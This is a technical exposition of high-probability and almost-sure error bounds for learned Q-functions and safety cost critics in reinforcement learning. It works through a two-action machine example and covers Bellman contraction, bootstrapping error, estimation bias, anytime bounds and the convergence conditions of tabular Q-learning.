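# High-Probability Error Bounds for Learned Q-Functions: When the Error Vanishes and What Safety Arguments Can Rest on It

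## The action-value function and how it is learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring high reward over time. Many of its methods use a Q-function, or action-value function, which is a table or formula that gives, for every situation and every available action, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then continues in some specified way. The agent has only an estimate of the true Q-function, built from what it has tried so far, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Engineers who want to prevent harm often train another estimate, of how much damage each action leads to, and block the actions for which it is too high. Both estimates contain some error. The usual justification for relying on them is a bound on the error that holds with high probability and shrinks as training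 goes on. To understand such a bound, one has to know what the true values are and how errors get into the estimates.

### The true values

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* using a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state.

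The running example is a machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can run it fast, which earns a reward of 1 per step and breaks it with probability 0.02, or slow, which earns 0.5 and breaks it with probability 0.005. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing more. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, is roughly the number of steps that matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is also an upper bound on the discounted total reward of any policy.

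For a policy π, the value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same Q-function, written Q*. An agent that had Q* could act optimally just by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

Q* has a second description, which makes it possible to compute. The Bellman optimality operator T takes any Q-function and returns another:

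(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. The operator T replaces each value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the old Q-function assigns to the best next action. Q* is the only Q-function that T leaves unchanged.

Suppose that fast is the better action for the machine. Then Q*(fast) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.98 × Q*(fast), which gives Q*(fast) = 1/0.118 ≈ 8.475. Running slow once and fast ever after gives Q*(slow) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.995 × 8.475 ≈ 8.089. This is lower than Q*(fast), so the supposition holds, and the gap between the two actions is 0.386. The gap between always running fast and always running slow is much larger, since a machine that always runs slow earns only about 4.785. Q*(slow) is close to Q*(fast) because it assumes that the agent runs slow for one step and then returns to its best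 behaviour. Gaps between Q-values are often small for this reason.

Why should repeated use of T lead to Q*? Measure the distance between two Q-functions by the largest difference over all state-action pairs, the sup norm, written ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞. Then for every pair (s, a):

|(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a)| = γ · |E[ max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′) − max over a′ of Q₂(s′, a′) ]|

≤ γ · E[ max over a′ of |Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₂(s′, a′)| ]

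≤ γ · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞

The rewards cancel in the first line. The second line holds because two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries, and the third because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. So T shrinks sup-norm distances to at most γ times their original size, which is called γ-contraction. Setting Q₂ = Q* shows that k applications of T reduce the error of any starting guess to at most γ^k times its original size. If the guess for the working machine is zero for both actions, the error starts at 8.475 and falls to 7.589 after one application, slightly lower than the factor of 0.9 guarantees. After 64 applications, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01.

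### Learning from samples

All this assumes that someone knows the failure probabilities. An agent that has to find out by running the machine sees only single outcomes: it ran fast, it earned 1, the machine still works. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, a doctoral thesis, described an algorithm for this case, Q-learning, together with a sketch of a proof that it converges. After each step the agent changes one entry of its table:

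Q_t(s, a) = (1 − α_t) · Q_{t−1}(s, a) + α_t · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q_{t−1}(s′, a′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the target, and the step size α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards it. The target averaged over next states equals (TQ_{t−1})(s, a), so the update is a noisy, partial application of the Bellman operator. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full proof that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if they are stored in a table, the step sizes are suitable and every action is tried repeatedly in every state. They describe the maximum in the target as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the next state, and warn that early in learning the values may not accurately reflect the policy they imply.

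Individual updates to the machine's table are noisy. Suppose both entries are 8 and α is 0.1. A fast run that goes well has the target 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and raises the entry for fast to 8.02. A fast run that breaks the machine has the target 1, because no further reward follows, and lowers the entry to 7.3. The average change is an increase of 0.0056, which is in the right direction. But it combines long runs of small gains with an occasional loss 35 times as large, so after a few hundred steps the entry may well be too high because of sampling noise, merely because the machine has failed less often than usual.

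The other source of error is the table itself. The target includes the agent's own earlier estimates, a practice called bootstrapping, so errors in those estimates carry over into the target. If both entries were 10 and the agent averaged the targets from a million fast runs without updating the table, it would get 1 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 10 = 9.82. This average would have almost no noise but would still be 1.345 too high.

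Chen and colleagues separate the two sources exactly, for the version of the algorithm that updates every entry at every step. Write Δ_t for the error Q_t − Q*, V(s) for the largest Q-value in state s, P for the average over true next states, and P_t for the single next state drawn at step t. Then:

Δ_t = (1 − α_t) · Δ_{t−1} + γα_t · P_t(V_{t−1} − V*) + γα_t · (P_t − P)V*

The first term is old error that the update has not yet overwritten. The second is error from the estimate of the next state's value, and the third is fresh sampling noise, which is zero on average. Small steps let the noise cancel over many updates, but they also leave more of the old error after each one, and the error in the second term shrinks only as fast as the contraction allows. Every convergence rate for Q-learning reflects some balance between averaging out noise and removing old error.

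Bootstrapping also makes a low training loss weak evidence of accurate values. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a fixed policy on a chain of H steps with no randomness and no discounting. The error at any point of the chain is exactly the sum of the residuals from there to the end, where a residual is the difference between an estimate and its one-step target. If the residuals behave like independent noise with mean square L, the typical error at the start is about √(H·L). A chain of 100 steps with a typical residual of 0.1 is therefore off by about 1 at its first state, and by as much as 10 if the residuals all have the same sign. A discount factor γ limits this accumulation to on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

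Experiments support this. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports high Q-errors for one-step learning with neural networks on a long chain with two actions, and neither larger models nor lower learning rates helped much. One remedy is to bootstrap less often. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses targets that sum h observed rewards before adding the estimate, which changes the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ^h). At γ = 0.9 and h = 5, the factor falls from 10 to about 2.4. The target still includes the estimate, but gives it less weight.

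Noise and bootstrapping together also produce a bias. Suppose two actions have equal true value and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Neither estimate is biased, but the larger of the two is too high by 1 in three cases out of four and too low by 1 in the fourth, so it is too high by 0.5 on average. The maximum in the Q-learning target favors overestimates in the same way and passes them on to earlier states. Chen and colleagues cite this overestimation as a common explanation of why plain Q-learning needs more data than the best known methods when there are two or more actions.

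### A separate critic for cost

Running the machine fast maximises reward but breaks the machine sooner. One could subtract a penalty for failure from the reward and keep a single Q-function, but somebody has to choose the penalty. For the machine, slow becomes the better policy only when the penalty exceeds about 30 units of reward. This threshold is hard to guess from the task description and changes whenever the task does. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning therefore uses a constrained Markov decision process, which has a cost function as well as a reward function. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected discounted cost below a stated limit.

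A cost critic is a learned Q-function for that cost. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one separately because a designer can easily recognise that a walking robot has fallen but can't easily specify in advance which actions will make it fall. They give the agent a signal that indicates only whether it has failed, end the episode on failure, and train a critic to predict the discounted probability of future failure. They train the critic where falls are tolerable, then use it in new tasks to rule out actions whose predicted risk is too high. This reuse depends on keeping risk separate from reward, because a critic that combined them would be of little use once the reward changed.

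Which future should the critic assume? Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, a method that blends an agent's choices with those of a safer policy, take the most careful one. Their target is the minimal discounted cost: the cost of taking action a now and then behaving as safely as possible. It obeys the same kind of equation as Q*, with a minimum in place of the maximum:

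Q_c*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ of Q_c*(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the expected immediate cost. The contraction argument still holds, because two minima also differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead trains its critic on what the current policy does, because it treats cost as a by-product of the agent's behaviour rather than what the agent optimises. Srinivasan and colleagues are closer to this approach, since they evaluate a policy from which the critic has already removed the risky actions.

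The choice changes the numbers a good deal. Let a failure of the machine cost 1, counted in the step in which it happens. If the agent runs slow from now on, the expected discounted cost is 0.005/(1 − 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0478, which is the minimal cost of running slow now. One fast step followed by slow running costs 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.0478 ≈ 0.0622. A critic that evaluated the policy of always running fast would put the same fast step at 0.169. The lower figure is what the agent could still achieve, and it describes the risk fairly only if the agent does run slow afterwards.

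| | Fast | Slow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, discounted reward | 8.475 | 8.089 | 0.386, in favour of fast |
| Minimal discounted cost | 0.0622 | 0.0478 | 0.0144, in favour of slow |

Taking the minimum over noisy cost estimates gives a value that is too low, just as taking the maximum gives one that is too high. The underestimate is more dangerous because it makes unsafe actions look safer than they are. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this bias in two established safe-learning methods. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found the estimates consistently too low across their test environments. Those methods take no explicit minimum over actions, but the policy has a similar effect because it drifts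 towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) contrasts reward critics, which can tolerate considerable error as long as they rank the actions correctly, with cost critics, which must also get the level right to enforce a limit. With a limit of 0.05 for the machine, slow passes and fast does not. If both estimates are too low by 0.013, the ranking is unchanged but fast also passes. To guard against such underestimates, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. With this limit, however, an overestimate of only 0.003 rules out both actions.

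The cost gap in the table is about 27 times smaller than the reward gap, partly because of the units. Assigning a failure a cost of 100 would raise the cost gap to 1.44, but the noise would grow by the same factor, so each gap should be compared with its noise. Even with perfect estimates for the next state, the target after a single fast run has a standard deviation of about 1.07 for reward, which is 2.8 times the gap, and about 0.134 for cost, which is more than nine times the gap. The agent therefore needs roughly eleven times as many runs to tell the two actions apart on safety as it needs to do so equally well on reward, and it learns the most about safety from runs in which the machine breaks.

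## What a high-probability error bound states

In its basic form, the guarantee concerns a number of training steps t chosen in advance and a tolerance δ between 0 and 1:

with probability at least 1 − δ, ‖Q_t − Q*‖∞ ≤ ε(t, δ)

For every fixed δ, the bound ε(t, δ) tends to zero as t grows. For example, if ε(10,000, 0.05) = 0.3, a training run of 10,000 steps has at least a 95% chance of ending with every table entry within 0.3 of its true value.

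### Probability, truth and distance

The probability is over the randomness in training, namely which next states followed each action and which actions the agent tried. Once training stops, the table is fixed and so is its error. Suppose an agent fits its values to 100 fast runs of the machine, which breaks with probability 0.02 in each. With probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, it never sees a failure. It then values running fast at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of the true value of 8.475. Copying this table to a thousand machines gives them all the same error. The 13% is the chance that training produces such a table, and using the table more often doesn't reduce its error.

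The "true" values in the bound are those for the training environment and the training reward. If the machines in the field are older and break with probability 0.05 when run fast, the correct value there is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.90. A table that converges to 8.475 ends up about 1.58 too high, and more training only brings it closer to 8.475. Training also converges to the wrong values if the designer left something out of the reward.

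Error bounds also differ in which policy's Q-function they treat as the true one. Bounds for Q-learning use Q*, and bounds for methods that evaluate a fixed policy π use Q^π. A critic that has learned the machine's minimal discounted cost almost perfectly still underestimates the cost of a fast step by about 0.107 if the agent keeps running fast. When the policy changes during training, a bound for the old policy does not apply to the new one.

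The sup norm covers every state-action pair, including pairs the agent almost never meets. Some bounds control an average error instead, usually weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If a pair makes up one in 10,000 samples and its entry is wrong by 8, it adds only 0.0008 to that average. A sup-norm bound implies the same bound on any weighted average, but converting in the other direction multiplies the bound by 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the frequency of the rarest pair. Both kinds of bound are in the units of the Q-function. An error of 0.1 is small compared with the machine's reward values of around 8 but larger than either of its minimal discounted costs.

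### From sample counts to an error curve

Many papers instead give a sample complexity, the number of samples N(ε, δ) that is enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting N(ε, δ) equal to t and solving for ε recovers the error curve. If N(ε, δ) = C · log(1/δ)/ε², then ε(t, δ) = √(C · log(1/δ)/t). Halving this bound takes four times as many samples.

The resulting curve does not always describe a single training run. *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2022) bounds the expected error of Q-learning with a constant step size α. The bound is the sum of a constant proportional to √α and terms that shrink geometrically at a rate set by ρ = 1 − α · μ_min · (1 − γ). Bringing the constant below ε requires a step size proportional to ε², and the geometric terms then take on the order of 1/α steps to become negligible. The sample complexity is therefore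 of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, and solving for the error gives a curve that falls as 1/√t. But each point on that curve belongs to a run with a different step size. For any one run, the bound levels off at the constant, however long training lasts.

### Five forms of the guarantee

Here e_t denotes the error ‖Q_t − Q*‖∞. The literature contains five kinds of statement that e_t becomes small, and they differ in strength.

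| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bound in expectation | E[e_t] ≤ m(t), where m(t) → 0 |
| Fixed-time bound | For each t separately, e_t ≤ ε(t, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Convergence in probability | For every η > 0, the probability that e_t > η tends to 0 |
| Almost-sure convergence | With probability 1, e_t → 0 |
| Anytime bound | With probability at least 1 − δ, e_t ≤ ε(t, δ) for all t at once |

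Markov's inequality converts a bound in expectation into a fixed-time bound. The probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds η is at most its mean divided by η, so a mean error of 0.01 leaves at most a 10% chance of an error above 0.1. If the mean error at time t is at most m(t), then the error is at most ε(t, δ) = m(t)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Lee converts his result this way, and the guaranteed probability that the error stays within a given threshold tends to one only if both t grows and the step size goes to zero.

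The conversion gives a loose bound when δ is small. With the same mean error of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 10,000, although the machine's error can't exceed 10 if its table starts with values between 0 and 10. A bound on the mean square gives a tighter result. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, applying Markov's inequality to e_t² gives a bound of 10 at the same δ, which still adds nothing to the limit already known. The survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) notes that this method shows only that the probability of exceeding a threshold falls as a power of the threshold. Proofs that bound this probability directly often give an error bound proportional to √log(1/δ), which grows by a factor of only about 2.4 between δ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

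Going from a fixed-time bound back to a bound in expectation requires a limit on how large the error can be. An error equal to t² with probability 1/t, and zero otherwise, converges to zero in probability while its mean, t, grows without limit. If the error never exceeds some number B, however, then

E[e_t] ≤ ε(t, δ) + δ · B

With B = 10, a fixed-time bound of 0.1 at δ = 0.01 gives a mean error of at most 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. Both terms go to zero if δ shrinks slowly as t grows.

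Tabular Q-learning satisfies this condition because each update averages the old entry with the target. If all the machine's entries lie between 0 and 10, the target is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so no update can leave that range. Some value-learning methods lack this property, and *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and two actions. The agent picks each action half the time but estimates the value of always taking the first, so its update doubles the target whenever it takes the first action. Each such update raises the estimate v by α_t · (2 + 0.8v). Taking the first action enough times in a row pushes v past any limit set in advance, and taking it n times in a row has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The estimates still converge, but no constant B bounds them in every run.

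Convergence in probability is equivalent to having, for every δ, a fixed-time bound ε(t, δ) that tends to zero. Given such bounds, for any η > 0, ε(t, δ) eventually falls below η, and from then on the probability of an error above η is at most δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the error converges in probability. Conversely, if the error converges in probability, its (1 − δ)-quantile at time t is a valid ε(t, δ) and tends to zero. This quantile exists even if no one can calculate it, so a theorem with a fixed-time bound adds only an explicit formula for ε(t, δ).

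Almost-sure convergence and anytime bounds both concern whole training runs. If an anytime bound that tends to zero holds for every δ, the error converges to zero with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, and therefore with probability 1. This inference requires the same algorithm for every δ. If the step size depends on δ, each bound describes a different algorithm, and each algorithm's error is only shown to converge with probability at least 1 − δ.

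Conversely, suppose the error converges to zero almost surely. Then the largest error from time t onwards also tends to zero almost surely, and therefore in probability. So there are times t₁ < t₂ < … such that the chance of any error above 1/k after t_k is at most δ/2^k. These chances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 1/k after t_k for every k, which is an anytime bound. Watkins and Dayan's theorem that Q-learning converges with probability 1 therefore implies that anytime bounds exist, but it doesn't provide the times t_k.

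Almost-sure convergence also implies convergence in probability, because whenever the error at time t exceeds η, the largest error from t onwards does too.

### Large errors that keep returning

The reverse implication fails. Suppose the error equals 1 with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise, independently at each time t. Its mean is 1/t, which tends to zero. For δ = 0.01, the fixed-time bound is zero from t = 100 onwards. At each of these times, the error is zero with probability at least 0.99, and this probability increases with t.

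Now consider a whole run. The probability that no large error occurs after time n and up to time m is

(1 − 1/(n+1)) · (1 − 1/(n+2)) · … · (1 − 1/m) = n/m

because the product telescopes. Between times 100 and 10,000, the chance of avoiding a large error is therefore 1%. Between 10,000 and a million it is again 1%. With probability 1, large errors recur infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals.

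Errors in Q-learning are dependent across steps because a small step size keeps each table close to the previous one. This dependence tends to prolong periods of large error, but neither it nor a fixed-time bound rules out such periods.

This matters whenever someone uses the table at more than one time, or lets the data determine when to use it. An engineer who decides beforehand to stop after a million steps and deploy the result needs only a fixed-time bound. An agent that consults its current cost critic at every step of training needs the estimates to be good at all those steps simultaneously. So does an engineer who watches the run and stops when the numbers look good, because they may look good when the error is large. In the example, a rule that stops at the first large error after time 100 will stop with probability 1, even though the fixed-time bound at each time is zero.

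### A union bound over time

One can often repair a fixed-time bound by giving each time its own, smaller tolerance. Let

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these tolerances add up to δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε(t, δ_t) at every time t ≥ 1.

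When the original bound depends on log(1/δ), replacing δ with δ_t has a small effect, because log(1/δ_t) = log(1/δ) + 2 log t + 0.498. For δ = 0.01 and t = 1,000,000, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 32.7. A bound proportional to √(log(1/δ)/t) becomes about 2.7 times as large at that t and still tends to zero as t grows.

A bound obtained from Markov's inequality fares much worse, becoming m(t) · π²t²/(6δ), which tends to zero only if the mean error falls faster than 1/t². Qian and colleagues likewise note, for almost-sure rates, that a bound on the mean is enough for this argument only if the failure probabilities it yields have a finite sum. The recurring error above rightly fails this condition. Its probability of being large, 1/t, is always greater than δ_t, so the repaired bound equals 1 at every time.

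The union bound also requires all the fixed-time bounds to apply to the same run. Qian and colleagues list three earlier high-probability bounds proved specifically for Q-learning, none of which holds at all times. In at least one of them, the constant step size depends on a run length chosen beforehand. Changing the run length changes the algorithm, so combining the bounds for different lengths does not bound the error of the intermediate tables in any one run.

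### An anytime bound for Q-learning

Chen, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2023), in *Concentration of Contractive Stochastic Approximation*, prove an anytime bound for a single, fixed schedule of step sizes, α_t = α/(t + h). Each sample consists of a state, an action and a next state, and the samples are independent draws from one distribution in which every pair has positive probability. For any starting time t₀ ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all t ≥ t₀:

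e_t² ≤ C · [ log(1/δ)/(t + h) + (h/(t + h))^b + (1 + log((t + 1)/√t₀))/(t + h) ]

The left side is the squared error, so e_t itself falls roughly as 1/√t. The first term in the brackets grows with the required confidence. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it.

The second term is the error remaining from the initial table. Its exponent is b = μ_min · (1 − γ) · α/2, and the theorem requires α to be large enough for b to exceed 1, so this term eventually falls faster than the others. The offset h keeps the early steps small despite the large α. For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and four state-action pairs sampled equally often, μ_min is 0.25 and α must exceed 80.

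The third term contains ordinary sampling noise and the increase needed for the bound to hold at all later times. Chen and colleagues obtain this increase from a union bound with tolerances t₀ · δ/(t(t + 1)), which add up to δ when summed from t₀ onwards. A larger t₀ makes the logarithm smaller. At t = 1,000,000 it is about 13.8 if t₀ = 1 and about 6.9 if t₀ = 1,000,000. But one has to choose t₀ before looking at the run.

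The factor C is proportional to log(|S||A|)/(μ_min³ · (1 − γ)⁵), where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. Chen and Maguluri's restatement of the theorem multiplies this expression by an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, with δ = 0.01 and the most favourable t₀, the first and third terms alone would require about 15 billion updates before the theorem guaranteed an error below 0.1 for the machine. The theorem establishes how the error scales with time and confidence, but it gives a poor estimate of a particular table's accuracy.

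The bound yields all the weaker forms. Setting t₀ = t gives a fixed-time bound, and integrating the tail probabilities gives a bound on the mean or any higher moment. Because the step sizes do not depend on δ, almost-sure convergence also follows.

The dependence on δ is mild because the noise in tabular Q-learning stays bounded. Chen and colleagues also study recursions in which the noise grows with the estimate. In one example, an update multiplies the error by 1 + α_t(Y − 1), where Y is 0.65 or 1.15 with equal chance and α_t = 60/(t + 120). The average of Y is 0.9, so the error shrinks on average, but half of all updates enlarge it. Over 20,000 simulated runs, the percentiles of the squared error rose before they fell. Their general theorem for such noise contains a power of log(1/δ), and the exponent is 19 in this example. They also prove that some recursions of this kind can't have a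 bound with a tail as light as the one for Q-learning. A safety argument that needs a very small δ therefore can't assume that the error bound for every value-learning method depends as mildly on δ as the bound for tabular Q-learning.

### Almost-sure rates along one stream of experience

Samples are usually not independent in practice, because the states an agent visits depend on its earlier states and actions. Qian and colleagues prove rates for Q-learning on a single stream of such samples, generated by a fixed policy that keeps returning to every state-action pair. Their step size depends on the total number of updates so far, as is common in practice. The only earlier almost-sure rate for Q-learning that they found, from 1997, assumes independent samples and a separate step size for each pair, based on how often the agent has visited it.

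For step sizes proportional to 1/(t + 3)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, they show that

t^ζ · e_t² → 0 with probability 1, for every ζ below 3ν/2 − 1

At ν = 0.8, the limit on ζ is 0.2, so the guaranteed decay of e_t is slightly slower than t^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many steps. As ν approaches 1, the guaranteed decay approaches t^(−1/4), at which halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. At ν = 1 itself, the proof gives only a rate slower than any power of t. Qian and colleagues don't claim that these exponents are the best possible.

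An almost-sure rate means that, with probability 1, the error eventually stays below t^(−ζ/2). The time at which this begins varies from run to run, and the theorem doesn't bound it. Someone who stops after a million steps therefore can't tell from the theorem whether that time has passed.

Their anytime bound fills this gap at the cost of a slower rate. It uses step sizes proportional to 1/((t + 3) · log^ω(t + 3)), with ω between 0 and 1, and a large enough constant in front. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 0,

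e_t² ≤ C₁ · exp(−s(t)) · [log(1/δ) + C₂ + s(t)]^m, where s(t) = log^(1−ω)(t + 1)/(1 − ω)

Here C₁, C₂ and the whole number m are constants that depend on the problem. With ω = 0.5, the factor exp(−s(t)) is about 0.0006 after a million steps and about 0.00003 after a trillion. Training a million times longer reduces it only about 22-fold, while the bracket grows. The slow decay comes from the step sizes. Qian and colleagues construct a noiseless case in which these step sizes make the squared error fall more slowly than any power of t.

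The errors in their experiment were still small. They ran Q-learning 128 times on a problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.5. The error rose at first, while the step sizes were large, and then fell. After a million updates, the median sup-norm error was about 0.0007 for ω = 0.2 and ω = 0.5, and about 0.003 for ω = 0.8. They credit a later paper by Agrawal and others (2026) with an anytime bound for the more common step sizes proportional to 1/t. Under that paper's conditions, the squared error along a single stream falls as 1/t up to logarithmic factors, close to the rate for independent samples.

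## Conditions under which the error tends to zero

Tabular Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 if the environment, the agent's choice of actions and the step sizes meet certain conditions. After Watkins and Dayan proved this, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave new proofs under weaker conditions. Write α_t(s, a) for the step size that the pair (s, a) receives at time t, which is zero if the agent updates a different pair. The premises are:

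1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
2. The agent observes the state, and the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.
3. These probabilities stay the same throughout training.
4. Each update uses a fresh sample, and the agent decides which pair to update before it sees that sample.
5. The reward for each pair has finite variance.
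6. The discount factor γ is below 1.
7. The agent updates every pair infinitely often.
8. For every pair, Σ α_t(s, a) = ∞ and Σ α_t(s, a)² < ∞.

Under these conditions, Q_t(s, a) converges to Q*(s, a) with probability 1 for every pair (s, a). Since the table is finite, the sup-norm error also tends to zero. A step size of 1/n at a pair's nth update satisfies the step-size condition, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite while the sum of squares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. Because no step size exceeds 1, a pair's step sizes can have an infinite sum only if the pair is updated infinitely often.

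Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded rewards, which Tsitsiklis weakened to finite variance. He also noticed that their proof implicitly treats the step sizes for each state-action pair as fixed in advance. That would exclude agents that use their current table to choose what to try next, as most do. His own proof allows the choice to depend on the whole history so far. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, point out that the theorem covers visits in any order, whether or not a random rule generates them.

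Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists peer-reviewed results that turned out to be false or to have gaps, and gives a computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges. The proof covers a single stream of experience under a fixed policy.

### Why the error vanishes

Tsitsiklis's argument works in rounds. Suppose that from some time on, the sup-norm error is at most D. As shown earlier, each update replaces a fraction α_t of an entry's old error with error from the next state's estimated value and zero-mean sampling noise w_t. By contraction, the error from the estimated value is at most γD. So the size of the entry's error is at most Y_t + |W_t|, where

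Y_t = (1 − α_t) · Y_{t−1} + α_t · γD, starting from D

W_t = (1 − α_t) · W_{t−1} + α_t · w_t, starting from 0

Each update multiplies the distance between Y_t and γD by 1 − α_t. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the product of these factors is zero, and Y_t tends to γD.

The noise term W_t tends to zero. If w_t has variance σ², each update multiplies the variance of W by (1 − α_t)² and adds α_t²σ². Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total variance added after a late enough time is arbitrarily small. Because the step sizes themselves sum to infinity, the variance accumulated before that time shrinks to zero. W_t also converges to zero with probability 1, by a standard theorem on sums of random terms.

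The error therefore eventually falls below a number slightly larger than γD, and the argument repeats with that number as the new bound. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% allowance for noise, each round lowers the bound from D to 0.99D, so 459 rounds take it from 10 to below 0.1. The proof doesn't limit how long a round lasts. Chen and colleagues observe that such asymptotic results give little guidance on how much data an agent needs.

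Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording one training step, with the oldest at the bottom. To take an action in a state, a player searches down the deck for the most recent card with that state-action pair. With probability equal to the card's step size, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with only the older cards. Otherwise, the player keeps searching for the next card with the same pair. If the cards run out, the player receives the pair's initial table value and the game ends. The learned table is exactly the optimal Q-function of this game, and under the theorem's premises the game increasingly resembles the real environment.

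The probability of running out of cards is the product of 1 − α over all updates of the state-action pair. This product is the weight of the initial value in the current Q-value estimate, and it has to tend to zero.

### Pairs that receive too little weight

If the agent never tries a pair, the deck contains no card for it, and its entry keeps the initial value. Suppose the machine's table starts at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent runs slow first, the entry for slow becomes positive and the agent never runs fast. The entry for fast stays at 0 instead of 8.475. The entry for slow tends to 4.785 instead of 8.089, because its target never includes the higher value of running fast.

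In a cost critic, the same failure makes an untried action look safe. If the entries start at zero and the agent never runs fast, the estimated minimal cost of running fast stays at 0. The target for running slow uses the minimum over both actions, so the estimated cost of running slow tends to 0.005 instead of 0.0478. The agent underestimates the risk of an action it has tried infinitely often because it has never tried the other one. A later section discusses the conflict between trying every action and staying safe.

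Step sizes that shrink too quickly have a similar effect. Take α_t = 1/(t + 1)² from t = 1 onwards, and an entry whose target is always exactly right. After n updates, the remaining fraction of its initial error is

(1 − 1/2²) · (1 − 1/3²) · … · (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1))

which tends to 1/2. Half the initial error remains for ever, without any noise. Bootstrapping makes this worse, since the target is wrong too. If both of the machine's entries start at zero and every update uses the exact average target, about 93% of the initial error remains, and the entry for fast settles at 0.63.

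The premise on step sizes applies to each pair separately, so a suitable overall schedule may not be enough. Suppose the agent explores some action with probability 1/t at time t, independently each time, and uses the step size 1/(t + 1) for whichever pair it updates. It tries the action infinitely often. But the expected sum of the step sizes at those trials is

1/(1 · 2) + 1/(2 · 3) + 1/(3 · 4) + … = 1

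and on average about 30% of the weight stays on the initial value. Early proofs avoided the problem by basing each pair's step size on its own number of visits. With the single schedule that is common in practice, one has to prove that the steps reaching each pair have an infinite sum, which Zhang describes as true under moderate assumptions but far from trivial to verify formally.

### Constant step sizes

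If the step size α is constant, the sum of the step sizes is infinite, but so is the sum of their squares. At α = 0.1, each breakdown lowers an accurate entry for fast by about 0.75, no matter how long training has lasted, so the error cannot converge to zero.

For plain averaging, where the target is the true value plus independent noise of variance σ², the long-run variance v of the entry follows from one update:

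v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², so v = σ² · α/(2 − α)

The target after a fast run has a standard deviation of about 1.07 when the next state's value is correct. With α = 0.1, averaging such targets reduces this to about 0.25. In Q-learning the target also contains the entry's own error, and the noise keeps adding to that error. If running fast were the machine's only action, the entry's long-run standard deviation would be about 0.70, nearly twice the gap of 0.386 between fast and slow. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the long-run standard deviation to about 0.22.

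Bounds for constant step sizes have the same structure. Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, assumes independent samples and bounds the expected sup-norm error after k updates by

|S||A| · √(αW/(μ_min(1 − γ))) · (1 + 2γμ_max/(μ_min(1 − γ))) + terms that tend to zero as k grows

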